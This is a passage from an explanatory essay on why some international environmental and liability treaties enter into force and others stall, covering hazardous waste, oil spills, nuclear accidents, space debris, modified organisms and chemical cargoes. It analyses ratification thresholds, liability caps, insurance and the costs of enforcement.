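Weighted thresholds avoid both problems only when no state has too large a share. Russia has about 4,400 of the world's 12,200 warheads, or 36%, so a treaty that needed states with two-thirds of the warheads to join would have given Russia a veto. Russia had about 55% of declared chemical weapons stocks and the United States about 38%, so the same rule would have given each a veto. The ozone treaty faced less risk of a veto because consumption was spread more widely. Weights also have to reflect the future problem, and those for ozone left out India and China.

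A treaty that takes effect after a set number of ratifications, whichever states they come from, can still attract the most important states. The chemical convention took effect without Russia, which had the largest stockpile, but Russia joined six months later. The nuclear prohibition treaty has the same kind of threshold and no nuclear-armed state has joined it, so the threshold can't explain the difference. The governments with chemical weapons had helped write the convention and had mostly decided to give the weapons up, and states that stayed outside lost some trade.

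A treaty can also keep a demanding list of required ratifications but let willing states bind themselves early. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, was to take effect once every state in the region had ratified it and the nuclear powers and others had ratified separate protocols. But any state could waive those conditions for itself, and the treaty took effect in 1969 among the states that had done so. Brazil and Chile ratified without the waiver and, like Argentina, became fully bound only in 1994, after Argentina and Brazil had ended their nuclear rivalry. The test ban treaty has no such waiver. States that have ratified it can meet to discuss how to speed up the remaining ratifications, but they cannot bring it into force among themselves.

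## Remedy treaties: waste, modified organisms, oil, nuclear accidents and space objects

Between 1993 and 2003 negotiators finished three civil liability treaties that have never entered into force. Unlike the test ban treaty, none of them lets named states block its entry into force. One needs twenty ratifications, another sixteen and the third only three, so a demanding threshold can't be what stopped them. Other treaties on paying for damage have taken effect, including those on oil spills, nuclear accidents and falling satellites.

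### Hazardous waste: who pays at each stage

The Basel Convention of 1989 lets a state refuse a shipment of hazardous waste but has no rules on who pays if the waste leaks on the way. Its parties adopted the *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation for Damage Resulting from Transboundary Movements* in 1999 to set those rules. Liability under the protocol is strict (victims need not prove fault) and passes from one company to the next as the waste moves.

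| Situation | Who is liable |
|---|---|
| From loading until the disposal firm takes possession | Whoever notified the importing state of the shipment |
| The same stretch, if the exporting government gave the notice or nobody did | The exporter |
| The same stretch, if only the importing state classes the waste as hazardous, and it gave the notice or nobody did | The importer |
| After the disposal firm takes possession | The disposal firm |
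| While rejected waste travels back | Whoever gave the original notice |

Dockers harmed by a drum of waste that bursts at the port of arrival would normally claim from the exporting side. If the drum leaks a week later at the disposal site, the people harmed would claim from the disposal firm, usually a local company. Anyone whose negligence contributed to the damage is also liable, with no cap on the amount.

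Each party sets its own caps on strict liability, but Annex B of the *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation* sets minimum levels for them. For the exporting side, the cap must be at least 1 million Special Drawing Rights (SDR) for shipments of up to 5 tonnes and 2 million for shipments of up to 25 tonnes, with higher minimums for larger shipments. The SDR is an accounting unit of the International Monetary Fund, worth about $1.44 in 2026, so a lorry carrying 20 tonnes of waste would need a minimum of about $2.9 million in cover. Proof of insurance must accompany the notice to the importing state, and victims can claim directly from the insurer unless a party has opted out of that rule.

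Insurance does not help if nobody can find the exporter or if the damage exceeds the cover. Colombia, with support from South Africa, Peru and Morocco, asked for compulsory contributions to a global fund for such cases, according to *Talking in riddles* (2000), a report in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth. The United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand refused. The European Union, which had been sympathetic to developing countries during the talks, also refused. The final text provides only that governments may use "existing mechanisms" and that the parties are to keep the question under review.

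Environmental campaigners objected that a company could escape liability by selling its waste to a broker with few assets. Compulsory insurance reduces this risk only up to the minimum insured amount. The campaigners also objected that the Protocol does not cover slow leaks from a dump after disposal is complete, which may cost more to repair than sudden spills.

The Protocol needs twenty ratifications to enter into force and has twelve, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation for Damage Resulting from Transboundary Movements*. The latest came in April 2019. Seven of the twelve parties are in sub-Saharan Africa, four are in the Middle East and one is Colombia. Of the thirteen states that signed, ten of them European, only Colombia has ratified.

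Philippe Roch, a Swiss environment official, said at the time that rich countries did not need the Protocol because they had their own systems, and that the main toxic waste problems would soon be in developing countries. His view matches the earlier two-state example, where the exporter gains nothing by joining.

That explains why exporters stayed out, but well over a hundred developing countries could have supplied the eight missing ratifications. They may have held back partly because of the Protocol's rules on scope. If the importing state has joined and the exporting state has not, the Protocol covers only accidents after the disposal firm takes possession. Joining alone therefore puts strict liability and compulsory insurance on the importing state's own firms but not on the foreign exporter.

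The Ban Amendment, a preventive rule under the same convention, did better, but slowly. It bars rich countries from sending hazardous waste to poorer ones. It was adopted in 1995 and entered into force in 2019, according to SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment agency. It also puts the cost on exporters, but the European Union had written the ban into its own law in the 1990s, so its members gave up little by ratifying.

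### Two European treaties and one ratification

The Council of Europe opened the Lugano Convention for signature in June 1993. It makes operators of dangerous activities strictly liable for the damage they cause, at home and abroad, and does not cap their liability. It needs three ratifications to enter into force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Civil Liability for damage* lists nine signatures and no ratifications.

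In 2001 a UN working group asked European governments why they had not joined the Convention. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Responses to the Questionnaire on the Convention on Civil Liability for Damage* (2001) contains eleven replies. In 1994 Austria had prepared a law to carry out the Convention, then shelved it until the EU decided what to do. Greece and Spain were also waiting for the EU, and so was Norway, which is not a member. Norway added that it had not known what Denmark and Sweden would do, and that its insurers thought the required cover was difficult to provide.

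Other governments objected to the text. Britain called the definition of environmental damage vague and potentially very wide, since it takes in landscape and heritage and does not exclude trivial harm. Sweden thought that compensation for harm to the environment itself needed more work. Switzerland would have had to amend several of its own laws first. (Croatia's explanation was that hardly anyone had heard of the Convention.)

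A treaty can stall indefinitely if governments wait for one another to join. In February 2000 the European Commission decided against joining the 1993 Lugano Convention on environmental liability and proposed a directive instead. The directive the EU adopted in 2004 requires public authorities to make polluters repair environmental damage, but gives private victims no right to compensation.

The Kyiv Protocol avoided several of the objections to Lugano. In January 2000 a dam at a gold mine in Baia Mare, Romania, released water containing cyanide, which killed fish along the Tisza river in Hungary. European governments adopted the protocol three years later to cover industrial accidents that pollute shared rivers and lakes. The *Protocol on Civil Liability and Compensation for Damage*, as published in the UN Treaty Collection, makes the operator strictly liable up to a cap and requires insurance.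 It applies only to damage in a party other than the one where the accident happened, so governments could keep their existing rules for domestic accidents. For harm to the water itself, it covers only the cost of measures to restore it.

Twenty-two governments signed the Protocol on the first day and two more signed later. It needs sixteen ratifications and has one, from Hungary in 2004, according to the UN Treaty Collection. Because the Protocol was clearer and narrower than Lugano and still gained only one ratification, vagueness was probably not the main obstacle to Lugano.

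Hungary had just been the victim of pollution from upstream, and the Protocol gives it no remedy until an upstream neighbour joins. Romania has signed but not ratified. Victims inside the EU also needed the Protocol less, because a 1976 ruling of the European Court of Justice, in a case that Dutch growers brought against a French potash mine, lets them sue a polluter based in another member state in the courts of the place where the damage occurred.

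### Oil spills: shipowners first, then oil importers

In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall with about 119,000 tonnes of crude oil. Governments responded with two treaties. The Civil Liability Convention of 1969, in force since 1975, makes the shipowner pay. The Fund Convention of 1971, in force since 1978, adds money from companies that receive oil by sea. Revised versions from 1992, each with more than a hundred parties, have largely replaced both.

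The treaties channel liability to the shipowner. Victims cannot sue the crew, the pilot, the charterer or a salvage company unless that person caused the damage deliberately or recklessly. *HNS Convention*, a guide by the ship insurer Skuld, describes the terms as an exchange in which owners accept strict liability and in return may limit what they pay according to the ship's size.

A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance up to the owner's liability cap. Parties must enforce this for every tanker that uses their ports, including tankers registered in states outside the treaty. An owner therefore can't avoid the requirement by registering in a non-party unless the ship also stays away from parties' ports.

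If the damage exceeds the owner's cap, the Fund pays the rest, up to a combined total of 203 million SDR. It raises the money through levies on companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in member states in a year.

This arrangement avoids the problem of one-way harm. A state that joins gains financial protection for its own coast, funded mainly by levies on importers in member states, and it does not need oil-exporting states to agree. A state cannot free ride by staying out, because the Fund pays only for damage in member states.

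The industry also wanted common rules, because a tanker that visits twenty countries could otherwise face twenty liability laws, some without a cap. Tanker owners set up a voluntary compensation scheme in 1969 and oil companies added another in 1971, both intended as stopgaps until the treaties were widely in force.

The United States never joined the oil-spill liability treaties. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, Congress passed a law that set higher liability caps and lets individual American states impose unlimited liability. Tanker owners can't easily give up the American market, so the United States can require insurance on its own terms without a treaty.

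The caps can leave victims with large losses. When the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the treaties made €171.5 million available, but Spanish courts later put the damage at more than €1.5 billion. An optional third layer of compensation, which raises the total to 750 million SDR, took effect in 2005 for the states that joined it.

### Nuclear accidents: a threshold that measured the fund

The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (1997) adds public money to the operator's insurance. The country where the reactor stands must ensure that the first 300 million SDR is available. Beyond that, all parties contribute to a shared fund, mainly in proportion to their reactor capacity. Half of this fund is reserved for victims outside the country where the accident happened. The treaty channels liability to the reactor's operator and normally lets only the accident country's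 courts hear claims, which protects the companies that supplied the reactor.

The treaty needed ratification by five states with a combined installed nuclear capacity of at least 400,000 units, each equal to one megawatt of heat. Parties must contribute 300 SDR per unit, and a further charge based on UN budget shares adds a tenth to the total. The smallest possible fund was therefore 132 million SDR, before applying a limit on any one state's share. Without the capacity requirement, five ratifications could have brought the treaty into force with almost no money in the fund.

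The United States ratified in 2008, bringing roughly 300,000 units of capacity. By July 2014 Argentina, Morocco, Romania and the United Arab Emirates had brought the number of parties to five, but they added very little capacity, and two of them had no working power reactor. Only Japan or France had enough capacity to make up the shortfall alone. Japan ratified in January 2015, and the treaty entered into force that April.

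Neither Japan nor the United States has much reason to fear fallout from the other's reactors. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan wanted foreign companies to help with the clean-up, while American nuclear firms wanted protection from lawsuits abroad. France, Russia, China and South Korea have not joined the treaty. Many European states, which do face risks from each other's reactors, rely on liability treaties from the 1960s.

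### Falling satellites: governments pay governments

The Space Liability Convention took effect in September 1972, five months after it opened for signature. A launching state must pay for damage that its space objects cause on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if it was not at fault, and the treaty does not cap the amount. For collisions in space, it must pay only if it was at fault. The victims' government claims compensation from the launching state through diplomatic channels, so victims do not have to sue in a foreign court or rely on an insurer.

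The treaty's main test came in January 1978, when the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed about C$6 million of this, the part it regarded as extra expense. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about a fifth of what Canada had spent, without acknowledging liability.

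The treaty has only a weak procedure for disputes that diplomats can't settle. Either side can request a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both have agreed to that. The Soviet Union could probably have delayed longer or paid less.

States made only this one formal claim under the treaty in its first fifty years, so joining cost the launching states little. When the two superpowers negotiated the treaty, they carried out nearly all launches, and debris from either could land on the other. Ratification also required few changes to domestic law, because the state itself has the duty to pay.

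### Modified organisms: repairing nature instead of paying victims

The Cartagena Protocol, which governs trade in living modified organisms such as genetically modified seeds, left liability for later talks. Many developing countries expected to import these organisms and wanted binding rules that would let victims sue, but exporters resisted. In 2010 negotiators adopted the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, which mostly leaves private compensation to national law and requires governments to deal with damage to biodiversity.

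If an organism causes significant damage, the operator must inform a public authority, assess the damage and take reasonable steps to contain and repair it. National law decides whether the operator is the developer, exporter, importer, grower or somebody else. If the operator does nothing, the authority may do the work and recover the cost. The operator must also act when damage is likely, so the duty is partly preventive. A farmer whose harvest loses value has no claim under the Protocol itself.

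The Supplementary Protocol needed forty ratifications and entered into force in March 2018. Roughly half of the first forty came from European states. The EU's members already had to apply the 2004 directive, which covers modified organisms and works in much the same way, so they had little law to change. The number of ratifications is therefore weak evidence of whether a state would accept new duties of this kind.

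The United States, Canada and Argentina, which are among the largest growers of modified crops, have not joined the Cartagena Protocol and so cannot join its supplement. Six large seed and chemical companies preferred their own contract, which lets states take claims for damage to biodiversity to arbitration.

### Chemical cargoes: thirty years to meet the conditions

The Hazardous and Noxious Substances (HNS) Convention extends the oil system to more than 2,000 other substances, including acids, fertilisers and liquefied gas. It is a good test of the explanations for the oil treaties' success because it has the same structure. Chemical tankers pass many coasts, compensation is capped, and ports can turn away uninsured ships. Yet the first text dates from 1996, and the treaty did not meet its conditions for entry into force until May 2026.

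The 1996 HNS Convention had 14 ratifications by April 2010, according to the UN Atlas of the Oceans' *International Conference on the Revision of the HNS Convention* (2010). It required only twelve, but the states also had to report at least 40 million tonnes of relevant cargo between them, and many sent no reports.

*An Overview of the International Convention on Liability and Compensation for Damage* (2018), published by the UN's shipping agency, IMO, identifies two problems with the convention. Governments had to report a vast range of packaged substances as well as bulk cargo. The owner of a liquefied natural gas cargo had to pay the levy, even if that owner was in a country where nobody could collect it.

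A 2010 protocol exempted packaged goods from the reports and levies, and raised the cap on the shipowner's liability for them by 15% to compensate. It moved the levy on natural gas to the company that receives it, unless the cargo's owner agrees to pay. States must now file a cargo report when they ratify and every year after that. A state that stops reporting before the treaty takes effect loses its status as a ratifying state until it reports again. Once the treaty is in force, victims in a state with overdue reports cannot claim until the reports are up to date, except for death and injury.

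For bulk cargo, the shipowner's cap starts at 10 million SDR and rises with the ship's size to 100 million. A ship of 20,000 gross tonnes, the unit for a ship's volume, has a cap of 37 million. The shipowner's insurer and the fund together pay no more than 250 million for one accident:

| Damage (million SDR) | Insurer pays | Cargo receivers pay | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
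| 60 | 37 | 23 | 0 |
| 300 | 37 | 213 | 50 |

The fund collects levies only after an accident, from companies in member states that receive more than a set quantity of cargo. Each company therefore pays less as more states join. In January 2026 the treaty had eight ratifications, from states that had received 22.2 million tonnes of contributing cargo in 2024, according to IMO and IOPC Funds' *Facilitation of the Entry into Force and Harmonized Interpretation* (2026). If the companies receiving that cargo had to cover the full 213 million SDR in the last row, they would pay about 9.6 SDR per tonne. At the required 40 million tonnes, they would pay about 5.3 SDR per tonne.

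The levy also gives states a reason to wait until their competitors join. If only the Netherlands joined, a chemical importer could avoid the levy by landing its cargo in Antwerp instead of Rotterdam. In November 2025 Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that they intended to coordinate their ratifications "to ensure a level playing field". Four of them ratified together in April 2026, and Finland followed in June. For these states, the critical mass was probably the group of neighbouring ports that compete for the same cargo, rather than the twelve ratifications the treaty requires.

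The reports for 2025 totalled 49.5 million tonnes, according to *Status of the HNS Convention and 2010 Protocol* (2026) by the IOPC Funds, which runs the oil funds. The last reports arrived on 29 May 2026, and the treaty will enter into force on 29 November 2027. Thirteen states had ratified it by the end of June 2026, but China, Japan, South Korea and the United States had not. IMO (2026) estimates that about 65,000 ships will need certificates of insurance.

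The shipping industry mostly supported the treaty. The International Chamber of Shipping's *The HNS Convention* (2026), a page by the shipowners' association, welcomed the ratifications and attributed the delay to the work of reporting cargo. But UK P&I Club's *Will the 2010 HNS Convention ever see the light of day*, by another ship insurer, warned that liability would rise drastically for the owners of gas carriers and their cargoes.

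### Four explanations and eight treaties

The histories suggest four conditions that could help a remedial treaty take effect. The table shows which conditions each treaty met, though some entries are matters of judgement.

| Treaty | In force | Risk runs both ways | Sums insurable | Organised industry wanted uniform rules | States can refuse entry without insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Protocol (waste) | No | Little | Probably | No | Yes |
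| Lugano | No | Partly | Doubtful, no cap | No | No |
| Kyiv | No | Little | Probably | No | No |
| Oil treaties | 1975 and 1978 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear compensation | 2015 | Little between the main parties | Partly, with public money | Yes, suppliers | No |
| Space liability | 1972 | Yes | Not required | No | No |
| Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur | 2018 | Little | Not required | No, own contract | Yes, for the organisms |
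| HNS (chemical cargoes) | Due in 2027 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |

The clearest difference between the civil liability treaties that succeeded and those that failed is support from an organised industry. Shipowners, oil companies and reactor suppliers wanted common rules because they do business under many countries' laws. A factory stays in one place and is subject mainly to one country's laws, so the Kyiv Protocol offered factory owners little they needed. The space and modified-organism treaties took effect without such support, but they do not rely on private companies paying victims through the courts.

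Liability caps and insurance are not enough to make a treaty succeed, since the Kyiv Protocol had both and failed. They may still be necessary when private companies pay. Norway's insurers doubted that they could cover liability under the Lugano Convention, and no successful civil liability treaty requires operators to insure in full against unlimited liability.

A state can refuse entry to a ship that wants to use its port, but a downstream state cannot turn back a polluted river. The Basel Convention already lets states that import waste insist on insurance for each shipment. Its liability protocol added little to that power and gave exporting states no new reason to join.

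Two-way risk fits the space treaty well but explains the oil treaties only partly, since a country with a long coast and few ships has much more to gain than to lose. The nuclear convention is evidence against this explanation because the convention's two largest members are an ocean apart. Whether the state that pays also benefits may matter more. The oil and HNS funds put much of the cost on the importing state's own companies, while the waste and river treaties put much of it on companies in a state that gets little in return.

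Governments might also be most willing to join when they do not expect to pay. Canada's claim was the only formal one under the space treaty for fifty years, and the shared nuclear fund has not yet had to pay for an accident. But states kept joining the oil funds, which have dealt with more than 150 spills.

An organised industry is easy to find behind a treaty that has already succeeded, and eight cases are too few to weigh the conditions against each other. The HNS Convention is a partial check, because it met all four conditions from the beginning and still failed in its first form. It succeeded after negotiators cut the paperwork and made the levy on gas collectable, and after states with competing ports agreed to ratify together. Favourable conditions may therefore not be enough if a treaty is expensive to administer or puts the first states to join at a disadvantage.

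## How enforcement costs fall on exporting and importing states

The remedial treaties that stalled mostly put their costs on companies in states that gained little by joining. Preventive treaties on traded goods face a similar problem. The exporting state pays officials to license shipments before they leave, the importing state pays officials to check them on arrival, and traders lose business when a rule stops a shipment. Some harm remains because officials make mistakes and smugglers lie about their cargo.

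Four common rules divide these costs differently when the harm falls on the country that receives the goods:

| Cost | Export control | Prior informed consent | Import ban | Duty to return goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing at exit | Exporting state, for every shipment | Exporting state, which must also notify the importing state and wait | Nobody, unless exporting states agree to help | Nobody |
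| Checks at entry | Importing state, lightly | Importing state, which must judge each notice and check what arrives | Importing state, along its whole border | Importing state, which must find the bad shipment |
| Lost sales | Exporting firms, and buyers who wanted the goods | Both sides, but only when the importing state refuses | Both sides | Few |
| Remaining harm | Importing state | Importing state, including harm from shipments it accepted | Importing state, from smuggled goods | Importing state until the goods leave; the exporter then pays for transport and disposal |

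Suppose a company must get rid of 1,000 tonnes of toxic sludge. Safe disposal at home costs $500 a tonne. A dump abroad charges $40 a tonne and shipping costs $60, so exporting the sludge saves the company $400,000. The dump earns $40,000, and the sludge does $150,000 of damage to people living near the dump.

An export ban costs the company its $400,000 and spares the importing country a net loss of $110,000. Prior informed consent could leave the importing country better off than a ban would. The company would pay up to $440 a tonne to send the sludge abroad, so the government could refuse $40 and accept $250, which would cover the damage and leave $100,000. But this works only if officials know what is in the drums and the money reaches the people near the dump. An official who doesn't know what is in the drums will accept $40, and so may one whose family owns the dump.

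### Hazardous waste: six steps before disposal

In 1988 Nigerian officials found leaking drums of Italian industrial waste in a backyard in the port of Koko. The exporter had rented the plot for $100 a month without telling the owner what the drums held (Webster-Main, *Keeping Africa Out of the Global Backyard*). Exporters had a large incentive to send waste to Africa, where disposal in the late 1980s cost between $2.50 and $50 a tonne, compared with between $100 and $2,000 in industrialised countries (Krueger 1996, *Regulating Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*).

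Developing countries wanted a worldwide ban on the trade. Industrialised countries wanted exporters only to give notice, after which a shipment could leave without an answer. The Basel Convention of 1989 settled on prior informed consent, which both the European Community and the OECD had already adopted in some form. The procedure stands in Article 6, which the UN's portal for environmental treaties reproduces in InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (2025):

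1. The exporting state, or the company under its supervision, sends written notice of the planned shipment to the importing state and to every state on the route. The notice describes the waste, the reason for exporting it and the method of disposal.
2. The importing state replies in writing. It can agree, agree with conditions, refuse or ask for more information.
3. Transit states that are parties have 60 days to reply, and the shipment needs their written consent too unless they have waived that right.
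4. The exporting state lets the waste leave only after it has confirmation of the importing state's consent and of a contract for environmentally sound disposal.
5. Everyone who takes charge of the waste signs a document that travels with it.
6. The disposal firm reports to the exporter and the exporting government when the waste arrives, and again when it has disposed of it. If they hear nothing, they must alert the importing state.

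One notice can cover repeated shipments of the same waste to the same firm for up to a year. A state can also ban waste imports altogether, and the other parties must then stop their companies from exporting waste to it.

Exporting states do most of the paperwork, but the importing state must make the hardest judgement, whether a distant firm can handle the waste. The exporting government has to confirm that a disposal contract exists, but Krueger notes that it need not check the contract's contents.

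### Sending the waste back

Under the Convention, if the importing state agreed to a shipment but the parties to the contract cannot complete it, the exporting state must ensure that the exporter takes the waste back within 90 days, unless safe disposal can be arranged elsewhere. If the shipment was illegal, the deadline is 30 days. A shipment is illegal if it lacked notice or consent, the exporter obtained consent by fraud, the shipment does not match its documents, or somebody dumped the waste deliberately.

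If the exporter's conduct made a waste shipment illegal, the exporting state must ensure that the exporter takes the waste back, or take it back itself. If the importer's conduct made it illegal, the importing state must dispose of the waste. When nobody can establish fault, the states must cooperate. Developing countries had proposed making exporting states responsible unless the importer or disposal firm alone was at fault, but industrialised countries rejected this.

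In the sludge example, a company that mislabels its cargo saves $400,000 if nobody notices. If inspectors catch it, it loses the $100,000 it spent on shipping and dumping, pays $60,000 to bring the sludge home and then pays for proper disposal anyway. That leaves it only $160,000 worse off than an honest company, so the duty to return the waste deters it only if it expects inspectors to catch more than 71% of such shipments. If it expects them to catch a fifth, deterrence would also require a fine of about $1.4 million. The Convention requires parties to punish illegal traffic but lets them set the penalties, and a separate protocol on liability has never taken effect.

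### How consent worked in practice

The procedure depends on an office in each country that can read a notice and act on it. By March 1996 only 65 of the 101 parties had told the secretariat which office that was. When an American environmental official followed up notices of chemical shipments to Africa, the offices either did not have the notices or could not act on them. Nobody could monitor the system centrally, because industrialised countries had defeated a proposal to send every notice and reply to the secretariat.

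Money also affected consent. In the 1980s Guinea-Bissau agreed to take about 15 million tonnes of foreign waste for $600 million, or $40 a tonne. The sum was roughly the country's annual national product (Hackett 1990, *An Assessment of the Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements*). A minister said the country needed money, and the government cancelled the deal only under pressure from its neighbours and others.

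The best early figures come from Greenpeace, which was campaigning for a ban. Krueger used them to trace 667 schemes to send waste from OECD countries to others between 1989 and 1993:

| Outcome | Share of schemes |
|---|---|
| Waste went for disposal or recycling | 41.7% |
| Importing state refused | 20.2% |
| Exporting state stopped it, or the waste went back | 11.2% |
| Planned, with no final result | 5.2% |
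| Abandoned, or outcome unknown | 21.6% |

In the two decades before 1990, developing countries refused about three-quarters of the 103 proposals on record. Krueger treats the later drop in the refusal rate cautiously, and the two periods group countries differently. The rate may have dropped because more exporters described their waste as material for recycling, which an importing state has less reason to refuse. The refusal rate is also a poor measure of success, because a high rate could mean either that officials were alert or that exporters kept proposing bad deals, and it excludes waste shipped without a notice.

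*Waste of Effort?* (Kellenberg and Levinson, 2013) used customs data on trade in 60 types of waste and scrap among 124 countries and found almost no evidence that the Convention reduced it. That trade grew from 45 million to 221 million tonnes between 1992 and 2008. Countries that ratified did export less hazardous waste, but their trade had already been growing more slowly, so the difference may reflect which countries chose to ratify. Customs categories are also a rough guide to danger, since a crushed car is recorded as scrap metal whether or not anyone drained its oil.

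For old ships, the consent procedure hardly worked. A ship usually becomes waste when its owner decides to scrap it, and the state where it is at that point counts as the exporter. NGO Shipbreaking Platform, a campaign group, points out that if a German owner sells a ship for scrap while it is in Singapore, Singapore is responsible. Owners rarely announce the plan before the ship reaches the scrapyard. BIMCO, a shipping industry association, acknowledges that owners avoided or ignored the consent rules and that most governments did not try to enforce them. States wrote a separate treaty on ship recycling in 2009, which took effect in 2025. It needed ratifying states with large enough fleets and enough scrapyard capacity, so neither shipping states nor scrapping states could bring it into force alone.

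### Why nearly every waste exporter joined, except one

The Basel Convention needed only twenty ratifications but did not get them until 5 May 1992. Most African states stayed out at first because the text did not ban the hazardous waste trade. The United States, Japan and Canada hesitated because they thought it too strict. The Convention now has at least 189 parties, according to vLex's copy of the UN status page, *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*.

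Parties to the Basel Convention may not trade waste with non-parties, so an exporting state that stayed out risked losing the countries that took its waste. But Article 11 allows separate agreements with non-parties if these are no less environmentally sound than the convention. This exception greatly reduces the pressure on the United States to join, the only large state outside the convention. Around 1990, American officials estimated that about 85% of the country's hazardous waste exports went to Canada, and a 1986 agreement between the two governments covers that trade.

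The Senate approved the Convention without opposition in 1992, so partisan politics is a weaker explanation for the American absence than it might seem. Successive administrations held that federal agencies lacked the legal power to carry out all the Convention's duties, and Congress never supplied it. Yang and Fulton (2017) argue in *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the Basel Convention on Hazardous Wastes* that the president already has enough power. Either way, a government under pressure from its waste companies to keep their markets open would probably have found a solution in 25 years.

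### A ban that exporters ratified more readily than importers

Developing countries kept pressing for a ban, and in 1995 the parties adopted the Ban Amendment. It prohibits members of the OECD and the EU, and Liechtenstein, from sending hazardous waste to any country outside this group, even for recycling. This moves the whole cost of control to exporting states, since customs officers in Hamburg must stop a container that officials in Lagos would otherwise have to assess.

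The amendment took effect on 5 December 2019, though older accounts, including Yang and Fulton's, describe it as pending. It binds only states that have accepted it and sets out no rights or duties for importing states, according to the Basel Convention's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment*. Japan, which has not accepted it, may still export to a willing developing country under the consent procedure.

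Much of the 24-year delay came from a badly drafted threshold. The Convention requires acceptance by three-quarters of the parties "who accepted" an amendment, a phrase that could refer to several different groups. Krueger thought the amendment needed two-thirds of the parties, and Webster-Main gave the number as 62. In 2011 the parties settled on three-quarters of the 87 states and organisations that had been parties in 1995, or 66, according to *Ban Ratification Deposit Box*, a tally by the campaign group Basel Action Network. At the same meeting, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and India dropped their opposition to the amendment's entry into force, The Maritime Executive's *178 Countries Agree to Allow the Ban on Exports of Toxic Wastes* reported.

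Ratifications by states that joined the Basel Convention after 1995 did not count. Croatia supplied the last ratification needed in September 2019, by which time 97 states had ratified, according to Agence Europe's *Ban on shipment of hazardous waste from rich to poor countries* (2019). If any 66 ratifications had been enough, the threshold would have been met in August 2009, going by the dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Basel Convention on the Control of transboundary Movements*.

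The ban now has 104 ratifications, including the EU's. Thirty-seven of the 44 states on the exporting side have ratified it (31 of the 38 OECD members, five other EU members and Liechtenstein). The seven that have not are Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. Only 66 of the roughly 145 parties to the Convention that the ban is meant to protect have ratified it. Most of the exporting states that ratified are in Europe, where the ban was already law.

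Importing states had little reason to ratify the amendment. It gave them no duties and no new rights, and any of them could already ban imports alone. In the mid-1990s, India and Brazil also worried about losing material for their recycling industries. According to campaigners in Oneindia's *NGOs flay India's stand at UN conference on hazardous waste* (2008), India backed "free movement of recyclable scrap metal" and sided with Japan at a conference that year. Industry groups called the ban patronising for treating every country outside the rich group as unable to handle waste safely. Brazil and Thailand ratified in 2023, but India still has not.

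African states also tried banning imports of hazardous waste into the continent through the Bamako Convention of 1991. It took effect in 1998, but only eighteen states had ratified it by 2002. Member states have to enforce the ban themselves, and Webster-Main describes them as often too poor to monitor waste thoroughly. In 2017 China, which has a much stronger customs service, announced a ban on 24 kinds of solid waste, which disrupted recycling across rich countries.

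Using customs data, Kellenberg and Levinson found no reduction in exports from rich countries that had ratified the amendment, but limited evidence that poorer countries that had ratified it imported less of the most toxic waste. Since the amendment requires nothing of importing states, their own import rules probably explain the reduction. The data end in 2008, before the ban took effect.

The parties later added controls faster by changing the Convention's annexes, which list the wastes it covers. Such changes bind every party that does not object within six months. In May 2019 the parties used this method to put most mixed and dirty plastic waste under the consent procedure from January 2021.

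### Modified seeds and mixed grain

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in January 2000, applies a similar consent rule to living modified organisms. Before the first shipment of a new organism that farmers will release into the environment, the exporter must notify the importing state and wait for its decision. The importing state has 270 days to decide, and a failure to reply does not count as consent. It can refuse as a precaution when the science is uncertain, and it can make the exporter pay for the risk assessment.

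Six exporting countries known as the Miami Group (Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay) opposed extending this rule to bulk grain. A cargo of maize may mix the harvests of hundreds of farms, and keeping modified grain apart would require separate silos, trains and tests. Under the compromise, a country that approves a modified crop for food or animal feed must inform an international database, and importing states decide under their own laws whether to accept it. The shipping documents need only state that a cargo "may contain" modified organisms.

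The Cartagena Protocol took effect in September 2003, after fifty ratifications, and has more than 170 parties. Uruguay, which joined in 2011, is the only member of the Miami Group to have done so. The United States cannot join because it is not a party to the biodiversity treaty under which the Protocol was adopted.

The concession on grain removed most of the exporters' practical objections, but gave them no reason to ratify. Parties may trade with non-parties as long as the trade is consistent with the Protocol's aim, so American farmers can sell to Mexico or the EU by meeting the importer's rules, just as they would have to if the United States were a party. Staying out also helped exporting states in a trade dispute. When the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged European delays in approving modified crops, a World Trade Organization panel decided in 2006 that it need not take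 the Protocol into account, partly because the three complaining countries were not parties.

Brazil, one of the largest soybean exporters, joined the Cartagena Protocol in 2003, before it had fully legalised modified crops. It then behaved much as the Miami Group had. In 2005 Brazil and New Zealand blocked agreement on stricter documentation rules for grain shipments, and the parties reached a compromise only the following year. A treaty can therefore gain a large exporter without getting stricter rules.

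### Antiquities: the harm is in the country they leave

The trade in looted antiquities reverses the usual pattern. The damage happens at a temple in Cambodia or a tomb in Peru, and the profit goes to dealers and collectors in New York, London or Geneva. The state of origin wants the trade controlled, but the market state would have to police its own buyers.

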